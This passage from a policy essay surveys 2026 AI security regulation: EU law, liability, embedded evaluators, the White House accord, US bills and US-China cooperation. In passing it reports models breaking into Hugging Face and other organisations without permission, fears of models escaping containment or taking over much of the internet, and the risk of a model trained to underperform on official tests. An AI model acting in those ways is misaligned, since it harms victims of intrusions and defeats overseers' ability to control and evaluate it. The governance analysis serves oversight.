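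- assess how attackers might misuse the product, and design it accordingly
- sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and with secure settings by default
- keep a list of the software components inside it
- supply security updates for as long as people are likely to use it, normally at least five years
- warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and send a fuller report within 72 hours.

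The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, and nearly all the other duties start on 11 December 2027. A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Authorities can also order a product off the market.

The fine alone might not slow down a company in a race. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 amounts to about $27 billion a year, so its largest possible fine is about $670 million. In the earlier example of a software company competing for a $10 billion market, six months of security work reduced the company's expected winnings by $1 billion. A $670 million fine wouldn't make that work worthwhile even if the company were sure to be fined, but a ban on sales in Europe might. The Act also makes being careful less of a disadvantage, because every competitor that sells in Europe has to do the same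 work.

The Act is hard to apply to AI products. Prompt injection is a known vulnerability with no reliable fix, so on a strict reading a company couldn't sell an AI agent that reads email from strangers, though on a lenient reading it could if it had assessed and limited the risk. The 24-hour reporting deadline also has a weakness. It runs from when the manufacturer learns of the attack, so a company that monitors its products poorly gets more time.

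The Cyber Resilience Act also covers products rather than what happens inside a developer's laboratory, so it does little to stop a spy from copying unreleased weights or a model from escaping during a test. The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. Its timetable let the European Commission fine them from August 2026. However, protecting a model adequately against criminals is much easier than protecting it against a major power.

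Liability lets victims do some of the enforcement. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. Businesses can't claim under it, so it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a draft in the US Congress, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Senate negotiators had earlier considered a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither proposal is law. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency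 could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

Liability works only if victims know that they were harmed and who was responsible, but most of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not. When a foreign government steals a model's weights, the main harm may be to national security, and no customer has much of a claim. Liability also stops working for the largest disasters, because a company worth $50 billion would lose everything in a $50 billion disaster and could lose no more in a $500 billion one.

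### Making neglect visible

Fines and lawsuits work only if someone finds the neglect, and outsiders usually can't see it. One remedy is Amodei's September 2026 proposal that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees'. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

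The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from the nonprofit METR had this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

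This kind of access could have helped at OpenAI earlier in the year. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in arrived only afterwards, but an evaluator already working at OpenAI in the spring might have heard the staff's complaints about monitoring and asked why nobody had acted on them. That would have depended on the agreed scope, so the scope matters at least as much as the right to publish.

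Some redaction is reasonable, since a detailed report on a company's defences would also help attackers. Security researchers normally give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a delay for that purpose does no harm if it has an end date. But a company can also use redaction and delay to hide something merely embarrassing, and readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the company withheld details for security or to avoid embarrassment.

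Karpf doubts that evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it, and the banks can face huge fines. Evaluators at an AI company would work beside people who have the same skills and earn far more. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and expects poorly paid evaluators to eventually apply for them. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

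The comparison also suggests that legally requiring an outside evaluator is not enough. American law required Enron to have an outside auditor, but Enron chose and paid Arthur Andersen. Under the Common Criteria for secure software, vendors likewise chose and paid their evaluators. An evaluator would be more independent if a regulator assigned it and paid it from a levy on all developers, but neither Anthropic's arrangement nor OpenAI's works that way.

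The White House has adopted a looser version of the idea. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't break into systems in unintended ways.
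2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

If the layers work, a warning can't easily stop with one busy manager, as the warnings at OpenAI seem to have done. But the accord has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

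Public opinion gave Trump a reason to act on AI safety. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing development would be good. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They are to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before there are standards to check, and they will write those standards themselves. Stan (2026), in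 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

The accord mainly addresses containment, the problem that had been in the news. Monitoring what a model does won't reveal a spy who copies its weights. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although many organisations use AI through their products and cloud services.

### Binding every competitor

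If only one company takes precautions, it may fall behind its rivals, and, as in Gan's model, they can still cause a disaster. Amodei therefore wants the whole industry to pace itself.

He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He has since changed his mind about slowing down, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of models could do without permission. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. His forecast is a guess, but the models' recent progress at hacking makes it hard to dismiss.

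His plan has three steps:

1. Each company accepts embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic could take the first step alone. The second raises a problem under competition law, because an agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly can look like a cartel. Amodei accepts that parts of the second step would need government support.

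Until then, Amodei relies partly on what he calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that after a few of these messages the other companies usually become more interested in those practices. This could work for practices that recruits can see and care about, but it has less influence on how companies protect model weights, because a careful company has good reason not to describe that protection in detail.

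In November Amodei published principles for a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists them:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models, and the government can block a model's training or use as well as its release.
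- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next one.
- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Blocking internal use matters for security. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before they were released, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

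Congress had three serious bills before it by early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in other ways:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
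| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use as well as release |
| Direct limits on pace | None | None | The regulator could set them |
| Republican backers | None formally | None | One |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's principles. It would let CAISI, the federal testing body, require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the inputs used to develop a model. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce because inspectors can count chips and computing time. Capabilities are harder to measure, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the official tests.

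The bill's emergency powers to stop a model would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become about 14 times as long in that time.

The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly the politics have changed. The original version from July, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), had Republican and Democratic sponsors and aimed to replace a patchwork of state laws with uniform national rules. The new version leaves stronger state laws in place, and the original Republican sponsor has not formally joined it.

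Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a bill passing but not of the president signing it. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

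AI companies are already trying to shape any such law, which is Karpf's main objection. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei's rules would make competitors adopt practices Anthropic already has, and that Amodei could revise his proposals whenever they got in Anthropic's way. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses a blueprint for federal rules that OpenAI published on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order on AI and security. One part of the blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Donations are another way to influence politicians. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump, according to The Straits Times.

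Karpf is right that companies shouldn't set their own pace, but Amodei now largely agrees. Stanton quotes Amodei's warning that "no one should trust self-regulation" as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. Amodei's proposed law would also let the government block Anthropic's own models. It is harder to say whether a government can set the pace well. The sudden suspension of two Anthropic models in June is probably one reason Amodei asks for a clear procedure that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

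A law could also require every company to protect its model weights. This would have to be a separate requirement, because the tests in these bills would show what a model can do, not whether it could be stolen. It would be easier to accept than a limit on the pace of development, because it protects the American lead. Stanton reports that Amodei wants strong security for weights and training methods partly to answer the fear that regulation would let China catch up.

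### Sharing the cost of keeping spies out

Making every company protect its weights doesn't settle who should pay. Suppose a security programme costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 10%. A theft would cost the company $3 billion and the rest of the country $20 billion. The programme would save the company $1.2 billion on average (40% of $3 billion), which is less than its price, so the company would turn it down. The country as a whole, including the company, would save an average of $9.2 billion (40% of $23 billion). A subsidy of a little over $800 million would change the company's decision.

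The figures are invented, and a government would have trouble finding the real ones because the company knows better than officials what the work costs and how much of it the company would have done without a subsidy. Once companies expect subsidies, they also have a reason to delay security work until the money arrives. A government could avoid this by requiring the protections that any company can afford and paying only for those meant to stop foreign states.

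Governments may help companies more by sharing information than by giving them money. Intelligence agencies know which groups are trying to break in and how those groups work. The agencies can also vet staff and use their own hackers to test a company's defences. RAND thought that companies would probably need such help to reach SL5, its highest security level.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security already calls for some of this help. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from the same year, would go a little further. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the bill would extend until 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without worrying about competition law. It would also require studies of how to secure model weights and data centres. The studies might be useful, but they wouldn't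 protect anything by themselves.

Help from intelligence agencies usually comes with secrecy, as Vint Cerf found when he worked with the NSA. An agency that helped an AI company might forbid it to tell competitors about a new kind of attack. The agency would also have the conflict of interest Anderson described, since a flaw it found in an American developer's systems might also exist in a Chinese developer's.

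Secrecy could also harm the research. Many of the people who build frontier models in the United States are foreign citizens, and an agency worried about spies may want to exclude them, which the June directive on Anthropic's models did.

The larger danger is concentration of power. A government that guards the weights of the strongest models is well placed to decide who can use them. Measures that keep spies out, such as isolated networks and very short access lists, can also keep out judges, journalists and outside evaluators. After Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, a company might reasonably worry about depending on the same government for protection. The danger is smaller if agencies advise and test while the company keeps control of the weights, and if independent evaluators and a congressional committee can see what both are doing.

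### What rivals can agree on without trust

An American law can't bind Chinese companies, and an agreement between the two countries to slow down needs a lot of trust, especially if either is very afraid of falling behind.

Inspections could help to build that trust, but they conflict with security. To check that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model, inspectors need to learn a lot about what happens inside it, and one of them may be a spy. Better security also makes each country's AI projects harder for the other to check.

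Some security measures don't have this problem, because a country gains from them whatever its rival does. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that the United States doesn't need to trust China, share models with it or slow down in order to benefit from cooperation. Both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through third countries, shared software and supply chains. On this reasoning, several measures look promising:

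- **Containing one's own models.** A model that escapes from a Chinese laboratory is likely to cause trouble in China too. Each side can use the other's published methods for testing containment without revealing its best models.
- **Protecting weights from criminals.** A gang with a stolen hacking model could attack either country, so each gains when the other's companies have good locks.
- **Repairing shared software.** Companies in both countries use much of the same open-source code, and a patch protects all of them. The cost is that both countries' spies lose a way in.
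- **Warning each other about accidents.** If an American model attacks a Chinese power company by mistake, Washington has a strong interest in saying so before Beijing decides that the attack was deliberate.

The last of these has made some progress. Trump hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit in September 2026, and Amodei applauds the steps the White House then took to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China and encourage further cooperation. These steps fall far short of an agreement on the pace of AI development, but they require much less trust.

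A hotline has limits. A government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so a warning is more useful if it includes technical details that the other side can check. The government has to know about the incident too, and a company that takes days to recognise its own models' work, as OpenAI did, can't warn anyone in time. The other government also has to answer. China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

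On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader agreement among countries that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China belong to the G20, and their leaders agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

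The compact is still a proposal. General principles are easier to sign than rules, but they change little unless someone can tell when a country has broken them. The part about disclosing incidents is probably the most useful for security, since it could lead to a common definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting one. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee called for in September.
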